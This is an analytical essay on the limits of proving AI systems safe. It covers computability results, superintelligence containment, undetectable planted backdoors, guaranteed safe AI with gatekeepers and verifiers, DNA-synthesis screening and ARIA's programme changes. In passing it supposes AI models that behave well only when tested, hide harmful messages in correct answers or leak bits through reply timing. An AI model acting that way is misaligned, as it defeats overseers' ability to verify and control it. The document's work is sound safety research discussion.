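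Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the undecidability of the halting problem do not imply that sufficiently powerful AI models will be unpredictable, although *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* draws that inference. Programmers can write the sorting program from the first section in a language that can express every possible program and still prove exactly what it will do. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always answers, is never wrong and works on every program. Proof-carrying code avoids this limit by using a checker that may answer "not proved", which means it refuses some safe programs.

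A related limit is that, whatever consistent axioms a proof checker accepts, some safe programs cannot be proved safe. For example, a program could work through every possible proof from those axioms and send an e-mail if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. Because the axioms are consistent, it never sends one. But proving this would amount to proving that the axioms are consistent, and Gödel showed that no consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. This limit matters little to developers, who can leave such a search out of their programs.

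Real systems also have limits that the programs in Turing's and Rice's theorems lack. A trained network that performs a fixed number of multiplications always stops, and an input of *L* bits can take only 2^*L* values. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone could in principle run the network on every possible input and check every output. For a 1,000-bit input, about 125 characters of text, this would take about 10^301 runs. The obstacle for a fixed network is therefore the amount of computation, as in the NP-completeness result, and not undecidability.

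### Containing a superintelligence

The best-known application of these ideas to AI is *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021). They consider a program *R* that takes the state of the world, *D*, as input, and ask whether a procedure could determine if running *R* on *D* will harm humans. Their proof that no procedure can do this for every *R* and *D* is the e-mail argument, with a harmful action in place of the e-mail. They conclude that no procedure can contain a superintelligence, meaning a machine far more intelligent than any human. IMDEA Networks, the institute where one of the researchers works, announced in *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* that controlling such an AI "would not be possible".

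The preprint *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) called containment impossible in principle. The 2021 version narrowed this to "total containment". It also added that the result concerns one algorithm that must work in every case, and that people can still predict whether some programs will stop.

One objection to applying these theorems to a superintelligence is that it would be one particular program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

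Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. They assume that a superintelligence can run any program and always has a harmful action available. It could then be told to "run this program, and do harm if it stops", so predicting this one machine's behaviour on every input would require solving the halting problem. The argument is valid, but CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary.

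Engineers could also let the AI run any program but limit what those programs can do. A web browser runs whatever program a website sends it, and nobody has a method for predicting whether any given program will stop. But the browser can deny all of them access to the files on the user's computer. Engineers could prove that the programs have no access by studying the operations the browser offers, without analysing each website's program. The isolation proofs for seL4 work in a similar way.

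The impossibility result also depends on how Alfonseca and colleagues define containment. Their control strategy must stop the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm and let it act otherwise. Never switching the machine on would prevent all harm, but it fails this definition because it also prevents harmless actions. Allowing only actions that are proven harmless would fail too, because some harmless actions would be blocked for lack of a proof. The theorem therefore rules out only a control that blocks every harmful action and no harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues object that complete isolation would sacrifice the benefits of superintelligence. That objection is fair, but the theorem does not show how much benefit a cautious control would sacrifice.

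They also argue that formal verification cannot help because it works only for highly restricted programs, whereas a superintelligence would use a language that can express any program and would take the state of the world as input. But seL4 was formally verified even though most of it is written in C, which can also express any program, so the language is not the obstacle. The need to describe the world is a much more serious difficulty, but it does not come from computability theory.

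To show how hard such problems are in practice, Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers, the machines that write the most symbols on a blank tape before stopping, among all machines with the same number of internal states. In 2021, mathematicians knew the busy beavers only for machines with fewer than five states, and about 40 five-state machines remained unresolved. Quanta Magazine's *With Fifth Busy Beaver, Researchers Approach Computation’s Limits* reports that researchers have since settled every five-state machine, even though the general problem is undecidable.

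The example is only partly reassuring. A five-state machine has just ten instructions, yet it took more than 30 years to confirm that the 1989 record-holder, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, was the winner. Even tiny programs can be extremely hard to analyse if they weren't designed to be understood, and a language model's weights weren't either.

### Building from parts already proved

Melo and colleagues call an AI system aligned if every output passes a given test, and they accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary system is aligned. They conclude that developers should build systems to be provable from the start, beginning with a few components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that provably preserve it. This produces an unlimited family of systems, all with proofs. They see their argument as support for Tegmark and Omohundro.

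The condition on how developers combine components is essential. Suppose the property is that a system never sends confidential data to outsiders. A component that reads customer records but has no network connection satisfies it, and so does a component that sends emails but cannot read the records. If a developer connects the two, the combination may send out the records, so the developer needs a proof about the connection as well as the proofs about each component.

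Melo and colleagues also describe a simple way to get a guarantee without analysing the network. A filter applies the test to each output and replaces any that fails with one that passes. At the invoice company, the filter could change every "approve" above $10,000 to "hold". A proof about these few lines of code would cover every invoice, whatever the network's weights, but the filter would still miss the forgeries below $10,000. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the test is the main difficulty.

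The filter works only if the system produces an output. A language model generates text one token at a time until it produces an end marker, and nothing guarantees that it will, so operators set a maximum number of tokens. An AI agent calls the model repeatedly, which adds an outer loop that may also run forever. Melo and colleagues therefore want every system to have a mechanism, such as a counter, that forces it to stop.

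The claim that guaranteed stopping makes a system's other properties decidable holds only under a further condition. Suppose a program takes a whole number *n*, runs another program *T* for *n* steps, and outputs "approve" if *T* has stopped by then and "hold" if it has not. This program stops for every *n*, but deciding whether it outputs "approve" for some *n* requires deciding whether *T* ever stops, which is the halting problem.

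A single limit for all inputs removes this difficulty. If a program can never take more than a million steps, it can never read more than a million symbols, so the number of cases to check is finite, though it can still be far too large. Melo and colleagues suggest aiming for something like 2^80 cases instead of 2^1,000,000. Even 2^80 cases would take a million computers about 38 years, with each checking a billion cases a second.

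### Complexity and compliance

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) argues that the limits on verification come from the amount of information in the thing being verified. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x*. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a string of a million random bits almost certainly has a complexity of about a million because no much shorter program will print it.

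Hasan puts the input, the output and the policy for a single use of an AI system into one string, *x*. *P*(*x*) is the statement that the output complies with the policy. The theorem is that for any sound proof system whose proofs a computer can list, there is a limit beyond which no statement of this form has a proof:

*P*(*x*) and *K*(*x*) > *n*

For example, suppose a program that searches through all the proofs takes 10,000 bits, and *n* is a million. Writing *n* into the program adds about 20 bits. If the system could prove for some *x* that *x* complies and has a complexity above a million, the search would eventually find such a proof and the program could print *x*. But then a program of about 10,020 bits would print a string that, according to the proof, no program of a million bits or fewer can print. A sound system proves only true statements, so it cannot prove this for any *x*.

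The theorem is correct, but it does not imply Hasan's corollary that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case whose complexity exceeds a given bound. The theorem shows only that no proof can establish both compliance and high complexity, whereas the corollary is about proving compliance alone. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that a proof system cannot prove that a string's complexity exceeds a certain limit. The combined statement would therefore be just as unprovable if the compliance claim *P*(*x*) were replaced by "2 + 2 = 4", which is easy to prove, so the theorem does not show that compliance is hard to prove.

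A simple policy shows that the corollary is false. Suppose an AI system sorts customers' messages, and the policy requires its output to be one of ten permitted words. A customer sends a million random bits and the system outputs "complaint". The string *x* has very high complexity because it contains the message, but the verifier can prove compliance just by finding "complaint" on the list. It can certify every compliant case this way, however complex the message.

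This policy also satisfies Hasan's one assumption about policies, which is that compliant strings are not too rare. That is, there must be a fixed number *d* such that, for infinitely many lengths, at least 1/2^*d* of the strings of that length comply. If the output and the policy together take up 1,000 bits and the message can be anything, *d* = 1,000 is enough.

Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output instead of relying on a universal verifier. This is a good idea, but if the corollary were true, it would undermine the recommendation, because nobody could attach a proof to a compliant case that had none in the verifier's system.

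### Safe, trusted and general

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the qualities in their title. They define them as follows:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know".
- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

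In the simplest version of Panigrahy and Sharan's proof, the AI system *A* takes a program as input and outputs whether it always stops. *A* always produces an answer, and the answer is always the same for the same program. They construct a program that runs *A* on the program's own text. If *A* outputs "always stops", the program runs forever. Otherwise, it stops immediately.

If *A* answered "always stops", the answer would be false. If *A* is safe, it therefore never gives this answer, so the program does stop. People who trust *A* can use this reasoning to prove that the program stops, but *A* can never give that answer, so by definition it is not an AGI.

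This conclusion depends heavily on the definitions, under which a system that helped a terrorist make a weapon would count as safe if everything it told him was true. A system that outperformed every scientist in the world would not count as an AGI if it answered "don't know" about one program built to contradict it. Panigrahy and Sharan state that their result does not exclude systems that are safe, trusted and general in looser senses, which could still be useful in practice.

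The comparison with humans is also uneven, because the human's proof assumes that *A* is safe. *A* could truthfully output "if I am safe, this program stops", but a conditional answer doesn't count as a solution under the definitions. A second AI system that assumed *A* was safe could solve the problem the same way a human does.

A truthful human would fail the same test. Imagine a program that e-mails Alice to ask whether it will stop, runs forever if she says yes, and stops otherwise. Alice cannot truthfully say yes, but Bob, who trusts her to tell the truth, can prove that the program will stop. The theorem applies to any reasoner faced with a question whose correct answer depends on the reasoner's own reply. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that human reasoning is superior in general.

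Their version with a time limit is more relevant to real computers because it does not require unlimited memory or time. Suppose *A* has to predict whether a program will stop within a million steps, and the program stops as soon as *A* answers "no". If *A* answers "no" in slightly less than a million steps, the program stops in time and the answer is false. A safe *A* therefore has to use nearly all the steps or answer "don't know", even though people who trust *A* have a short proof that the program will not stop in time. The problem remains when memory and time are limited, but still only for programs that use *A*'s own answer.

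None of this prevents anyone from proving that a particular system is safe. The theorem assumes a safe system, and such systems exist. For example, a system that always answers "don't know" is safe, though useless. The theorem implies that a safe checker will miss some true answers, and a chip that refuses programs without a proof already allows for this.

### Behaviour planted during training

Goldwasser and co-authors showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant some kinds of behaviour that nobody can feasibly detect in the finished model. This result is a bigger problem for provable safety than the halting problem, because it applies to ordinary finite networks and to deliberate fraud.

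The finding also limits what people can prove about a model they receive from a stranger. Suppose a fast method could usually prove that a finished model contained no planted behaviour, whenever that was true. It would find no proof for a model that did contain planted behaviour, so its failure would be a warning. The method would therefore be a detector, which the finding rules out for the models it covers.

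The finding concerns what people can learn from the finished model alone. Inspectors who watched the training, or who received a cryptographic proof of it from the developer, would have evidence beyond the weights. They could check that the developer followed a procedure with no step for planting behaviour, and that nobody had tampered with the random numbers used in training. These checks would not expose a fraud taught through the training data, as in the invoice model, but auditors with access to the data could look for the forged invoices. A company that buys a finished model has none of this evidence unless the seller provides it. The company can still filter the model's outputs, because a filter's guarantee does not depend on the weights.

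### A universal checker and a chosen system

Rice's theorem rules out a universal checker that could correctly accept or reject any program. The theorem about superintelligence rules out a universal checker for harm. Neither theorem prevents developers from designing a particular system so that it can be verified, then proving that it meets a specification.

Only two of these results affect individual systems. Gödel's theorem implies that certain safe programs cannot be proved safe from a given set of axioms, but developers can avoid writing such programs. The finding about planted behaviour shows that some models are practically impossible to certify from their weights alone, but developers can avoid this by making their training open to verification. The respondent in the forum exchange could still be right that nobody can prove an AI system is not malign, but these theorems do not establish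 that. If the respondent is right, the reason would have to be that the proof is too large to find or that nobody can write down what it should prove.

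## Whether "not malign" can be written as a specification

Anyone who wants to prove that a model is not malign must first define "malign". The word can describe a motive, such as a wish to hurt someone. It can describe a disposition to do harm under certain conditions, even if those conditions never arise. It can also describe effects, as when a doctor calls a tumour malignant because of what it does to the patient.

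Each meaning leads to a different kind of specification. If *f* is the function that the model's weights define, the three might read:

1. Motive: for every internal state *s* that the model can reach, the goal that *s* represents is not harmful.
2. Disposition: for every input *x* that the model could receive, *f*(*x*) is not a harmful act.
3. Effects: for every input *x* and every possible state *w* of the world, carrying out *f*(*x*) in *w* leads to no harm.

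The motive version refers to a network's internal states, so it needs a rule for reading a goal from the numbers inside the network, and nobody has a reliable one. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, consider requiring a chatbot never to give advice that it "believes" to be harmful, and point out that beliefs are hard to extract from an opaque model. The fraudulent invoice model would also satisfy the motive version if, as seems likely, it has no goal of defrauding anyone.

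The disposition version covers every possible input, so it is a property claim with the largest possible set *S*. Input and output alone can't define a "harmful act", because they can be the same for a forged invoice and an honest one. The effects version also covers states of the world, so it can distinguish the two invoices, but it needs a description of the world and a definition of harm.

### Two difficult cases

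Suppose a user asks a model 100 chemistry questions over several months. The model answers them all truthfully, and the user combines the answers to make a weapon. The model had no motive to harm anyone. It also satisfies the disposition version if the rule applies to one question at a time, because no single answer is harmful. A rule about whole conversations might detect the pattern, but the user can spread the questions over several accounts or several companies' models. The model is malign only under the effects version, which would also make a chemistry textbook malign.

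Dalrymple and colleagues suggest defining harm by comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Each possible outcome has a utility from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and each situation has a default utility, the level people could normally expect. In simplified form, an action causes harm if the outcome is worse than the default and a different action would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose utility is 0 if there is an attack and 1 if there isn't, and the default utility is also 1. If the model could have prevented the attack by refusing to answer question 57, its answer caused harm. If the user would have found the same answer in a library, refusing would not have prevented the attack, so whether the answer caused harm depends on which books the user could get. And if the user needed all 100 answers and had no other source, every answer caused harm, even if the question looked innocent.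 Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and admit that applying it in a complex world model would be a challenge.

Suppose a different model has behaved well on every input its testers tried. It has done no harm so far, but the disposition version also covers inputs they did not try. The model may fail on one of those, as the tampered sorting program did. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave well only then.

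Honest test results can go out of date too. If a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably low on roads like those. But other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them, and the car would then face situations the test did not include.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark, Omohundro and Russell, call their approach guaranteed safe AI. It deals mainly with an AI system's effects and has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model and produces a proof or a numerical bound that others can audit.

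For example, suppose an AI system controls the heater of a chemical tank that must never exceed 50 degrees. Engineers know that a one-minute burst adds between 3 and 6 degrees, but not how likely each value is. At 42 degrees, the verifier approves a burst because the tank can't exceed 48. At 45 degrees, it rejects one because the tank might reach 51, even if most bursts would stay within the limit.

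This check does not depend on how the AI system chose its action, so the engineers do not have to prove anything about its weights or motives. Even a system that wanted to wreck the tank could heat it only when heating was safe according to the model.

In the formal version, a policy π gives the probability of each action for every history of observations and actions. The world model *m* takes a state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what might happen next. It returns a set rather than a single distribution because people sometimes don't know the odds, as with the heater. The specification ψ assigns π and *m* together a number between 0 and 1, such as the highest probability of overheating that any of the distributions allows. The verifier calculates or estimates this number, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls in a permitted range,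 such as below one in a million.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are some of the levels:

| Component | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: an opaque simulator trained on data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 4: models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics; 5: no model, because the specification covers every possible world |
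| Specification (0–7) | 1: the intuitions of a panel of judges; 2: ordinary language that an opaque AI system interprets | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 4: formal logic in which neural networks recognise human concepts | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety; 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: informal tests; 2: standard tests | 4: automated searches for failures; 6: searches that would cover every input if they ran for ever | 9: a sound upper limit on the probability of failure; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

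They want a verifier at level 8 or above. A high level in one component does not make up for a low level in another. For instance, a level 9 verifier with a level 2 specification would prove only that the system does what an opaque AI takes the rule to mean. The rule that nobody can log in without valid credentials needs a level 3 specification, whereas "not malign", defined by effects, would need level 6 or 7.

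The guarantee can be a probability instead of a certainty. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that a policy is safe for *n* steps according to the model. The policy is then safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. If ε is 1 in 10,000, this bound is about 90 per cent for 1,000 steps and about 37 per cent for 10,000. No proof inside the model can establish ε, because ε limits how often the model is wrong about the world. Someone has to estimate it from experience, so the guarantee still depends partly on the kind of evidence it was meant to improve on.

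Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications become hard to write in open-ended settings. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could use a substitute that is easier to measure, such as a ban on answers containing certain words. But a substitute that tracks harm well in ordinary use may stop tracking it once a capable system searches for answers that satisfy the substitute, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

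Engineers can sometimes specify what a whole system should do more easily than what one part should do. For example, they can formally state that a car must never touch a pedestrian, because that is a condition on positions, but nobody can formally state what it means for the car's camera software to recognise every pedestrian correctly.

### Dickson's objections

Dickson's objections to the world model are more basic than his doubts about matching a proof to a physical machine. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the threats that matter involve physics, biology and people. He gives the example of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal verification tool to rule out certain failures in the onboard software, but they had no proof that the lander would land intact. He cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk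 of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

He also thinks that the worst threats are too complex to model. To prove that a chatbot's answer will not spread misinformation, someone would have to know where the answer will end up. The user might post it online, put it in a speech or e-mail it to a stranger, so it isn't clear whose minds to model. Misinformation is also hard to define, because even a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context.

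Even a perfect model would need data about the starting state. Dickson cites a project in which Google scientists mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes, and people still had to correct errors in the automated map.

His last objection to the modelling is that, although AI will help with proofs, there is little evidence that it will soon help with models and specifications, which he considers the harder part. Experts have already spent millions of hours on these problems, so he doubts that AI systems at the level of human experts would transform the work. He expects the necessary help to come only from a superintelligence, by which time it would be too late.

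Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate some of this and answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. This is true, but it doesn't make an accurate model any easier to build. They also argue that if an AI system can plan reliably enough to endanger humanity, then a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. That argument is weaker, because the dangerous system's knowledge might be spread across billions of weights that nobody can audit. The system would also need only one working plan, whereas a verifier has to account for every plan the system might try.

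### Which DNA should a machine refuse to make?

A DNA synthesiser builds DNA from a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T. Tegmark and Omohundro want such machines to be provably unable to make dangerous molecules, and critics have attacked this example more than any other.

One possible specification is that nothing the machine makes will ever harm a human being. This would have to hold for every sequence, every human body and everything people might do with the DNA. Dickson argues that checking it for a new virus would require simulating a whole body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell, with two billion atoms, for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that this specification would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

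A much narrower specification is that the machine refuses any order containing a sequence on a given list. If each listed sequence has 200 letters, the software compares every stretch of 200 letters in the order with the list and stops the machine if it finds a match. A proof much like the one for the sorting program would show that the software never skips a stretch. The proof would cover all 4^200 (about 2.6 × 10^120) possible stretches and would not require any biology.

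The rule relies on the list for its biology, so it permits a dangerous virus that nobody has listed. It also permits separate orders for harmless pieces that someone joins later, the same difficulty as with the 100 chemistry questions. In a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Omohundro describes a stricter rule, under which a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and the machine would refuse all others. He says that he and Tegmark never proposed a system that works out automatically which sequences are safe. A permitted list would stop unknown viruses, but it would also stop every new sequence that a researcher wants to try until the board approves it.

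Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, proposes something in between. She argues that to guarantee a virus cannot infect people, it is enough to check that none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell through any protein on the cell's surface. Each check would require modeling only a tiny patch of the cell's membrane. If a virus had 30 proteins and human cells displayed 3,000, there would be 90,000 pairs to check, a far smaller task than simulating a body. The rule would also exclude some useful gene therapies, because they enter cells too.

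This is a good example of replacing an impossible specification with a cautious one, but it covers only infection, so someone could still order the gene for a poison. Each of the 90,000 checks would also need a reliable limit on its error, and Ammann concedes that the wider defence system she would build on them is beyond current capabilities.

A commenter on Dickson's essay said he had attacked a stronger proposal than the one actually made. According to the commenter, simulating whole bodies would work in principle, but the proposal was to check narrower questions, and Dalrymple and colleagues had written about synthesisers that cannot make "certain pathogens". That phrase appears in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* in a list of relatively easy tasks, and Dickson's objection doesn't apply to that list. But it does apply to a later example in the paper, in which the AI system would reject any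 sequence that could be used to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and accept those that could benefit human health.

### Moving the difficulty elsewhere

Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that language models have too many weights to verify. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that guaranteed safe AI does not need proofs about large networks, as the tank example shows.

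His second argument applies directly to guaranteed safe AI. He says that using a world model, a specification and a verifier only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather have people work on the threats themselves, by asking what could go wrong and why it would or would not happen.

But moving a problem can make it easier. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. A verifier needs only the rules to reject every illegal move by a grandmaster, even if nobody understands how the grandmaster thinks. This helps most where the surroundings are simpler than the AI system, as with a tank or a chessboard. The benefit disappears when the surroundings include people because, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, a highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself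 be an artificial general intelligence.

The third argument is that verified tools made with AI's help, which Hatfield-Dodds welcomes, are no substitute for work on AI safety. Some proposers would rather have AI systems that serve as tools and never act on their own. But a user could turn such a tool into an agent by asking it for the commands that would make a robot take the best action, then running a short loop that sends those commands to the robot. Omohundro agrees that powerful tools are easy to turn into agents, and sees this as a reason to put a "gatekeeper" in front of anything dangerous, which would apply the method of proof-carrying code to each proposed action. This works only for machines that have a gatekeeper, so a robot without one would still carry out the loop's commands.

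### Ammann's response and the rejoinders

Ammann argues that a model can be accurate without being exact, in answer to the objection that no model of the world can be good enough. The model of the tank is right that the temperature never rises by more than 6 degrees, even though it does not predict the temperature after a burst of heat. She calls this a sound overapproximation, meaning a model that allows for everything that could happen and perhaps for some things that could not. Such a model can also work with less precise data about the starting state, because a thermometer accurate to one degree is good enough if the verifier allows for the error.

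Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, and the engineers approximated it with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but it is weak support for guarantees because, as she notes, nobody had a certified limit on its error. She would add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches control to a more cautious system if they diverge.

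Dickson complains that proposers promise a failure rate of zero. Ammann replies that a guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability of failure. If proofs are practical only over short periods, engineers can use two controllers, an advanced one and a simple backup. The advanced controller may take any action as long as the verifier shows that, for the next couple of steps, the backup could still return the system to safety. When the verifier can no longer show this, the backup takes over.

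A clever AI system might also hide a harmful message in a correct answer. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then either give that answer or decline, so each use conveys at most one bit of information.

She says that engineers can list the states a particular system must avoid without defining everything people value. AI could help find gaps in the list, and outsiders could inspect it. She also expects AI to help experts write world models faster, much as it already helps programmers write code. People would still audit the models, because an AI system that wrote them alone could introduce mistakes or deceptions. To show that a proof applies to a particular machine, she would rely on cryptography and secure hardware such as FlexHEG.

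Ammann considers the approach suitable for electrical grids, supply chains and other areas that scientists understand well. She does not consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is so open that a formal specification of safety "seems intractable". This is a major concession, because most people, including the participants in the forum exchange, have a general-purpose chatbot in mind when they ask whether an AI system is malign.

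Hatfield-Dodds replied in the comments that advocates defend the approach's feasibility by saying it suits closed, well-understood domains, but defend its importance by saying that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. He admits that the two claims often come from different people. He also calls it "risible" to claim that sound approximations can be tight enough to be useful, describes the programme as vaporware, and says that runtime monitoring would be pointless if people had a guarantee. This last remark is unfair to Ammann, whose guarantees hold only if the world model is right, and the monitor checks whether it is. Another commenter thought it premature to call a paper less than a year old "vaporware".

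The systems Ammann wants to contain include AI that may be unsafe to talk to because it can model and exploit human psychology. One commenter asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or a specification that rules out exploiting it. The commenter also asked what fraction of economically valuable work would be covered if the plan was to use such AI only for tasks with provably unique answers.

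Another writer suggests assuming that no message shorter than *N* bits can manipulate a person, limiting each use of the AI system to one bit of output, and allowing at most *N* uses. The suggestion is coherent, but the writer admits that nobody knows a good value for *N* and that the system could leak extra bits through the time it takes to reply. The limit would also make the system nearly useless for conversation, because ten words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 50,000 carry about 156 bits and would use up 156 permitted answers.

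A model of people can be sound if it allows for anything they might do, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. This caution causes little trouble in the tank example, because a burst of heat is known to add at most 6 degrees. Nobody knows a comparable limit on what a person might do after reading a paragraph. A model that allows for every reaction must include harmful ones, so the verifier would reject almost every paragraph. Nobody in the discussion explained how to avoid this.

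### What changed at ARIA

The largest attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA that began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple. Its two original aims were to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through gatekeepers.

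The programme has since dropped much of this plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why he stopped a planned strand of machine-learning research shortly before applications closed. General AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought they would soon have most of the required abilities anyway. ARIA moved that strand's £18 million to software tools for writing and checking formal models.

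ARIA also cancelled the second phase of its work on applications that combine software with physical processes. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the reason was that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Because of that hypothesis, the programme had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than open-ended chat. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

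Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan from May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will end in late 2027. In a call for proposals that closed in July 2026, it asked teams which security-critical systems they could verify with today's AI, and sought teams to attack the results. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and similar sites.

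Some of the earlier work on physical processes continued. One team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain, built mathematical models of its processes and identified promising uses. ARIA reports that the team is working with companies to build and test AI systems based on this work. The models do not yet show that an AI system can manage a supply chain under a guarantee.

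Dalrymple has become more pessimistic about reliable AI in general. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reports that he told the Guardian the science needed to rely on advanced AI systems was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure. He said the next best option was to limit the damage.

These changes partly support Dickson's objection about timing. ARIA found that AI became able to help with formal methods sooner than planned, which counts against his forecast, but dangerous abilities also arrived sooner. The changes provide little evidence about whether gatekeepers can work, since ARIA stopped pursuing the broader demonstration before anyone had tested it.

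### Narrow properties and open settings

ARIA's new priorities are close to what the critics had already endorsed. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to produce verified software, and Dickson thinks it is worth verifying the code of AI systems that may run power and water treatment plants. They have good evidence, because DARPA, the US military's research agency, has tested verified components on real vehicles. Ammann notes that these components, including seL4, withstood sustained attack by expert testers, even on a crewed helicopter.

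Both sides can therefore accept proofs that nobody can log in without valid credentials, that one program cannot read another's memory, or that a synthesiser's software rejects every sequence on a list. Dickson's arguments about modelling do not count against these proofs, although he would still want to inspect the synthesiser. Each specification refers to things that a computer can represent exactly, such as passwords, memory addresses and strings of letters, and does not use the concept of harm.

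The two sides still disagree about how far such proofs can extend into settings nobody can describe exactly. Ammann expects many separate guarantees, each for one well-understood system, to add up to substantial protection, and she thinks AI will make them easy enough to produce in large numbers. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that a world model can be conservative enough to be sound and still permit useful actions. A trial in a supply chain or an electrical grid could test this. Engineers would publish the world model and their estimate of ε beforehand, then count how often the real system departed from the model and how many useful actions the verifier rejected. Hatfield-Dodds has said he would love to see a demonstration project, even if it meant losing a bet.
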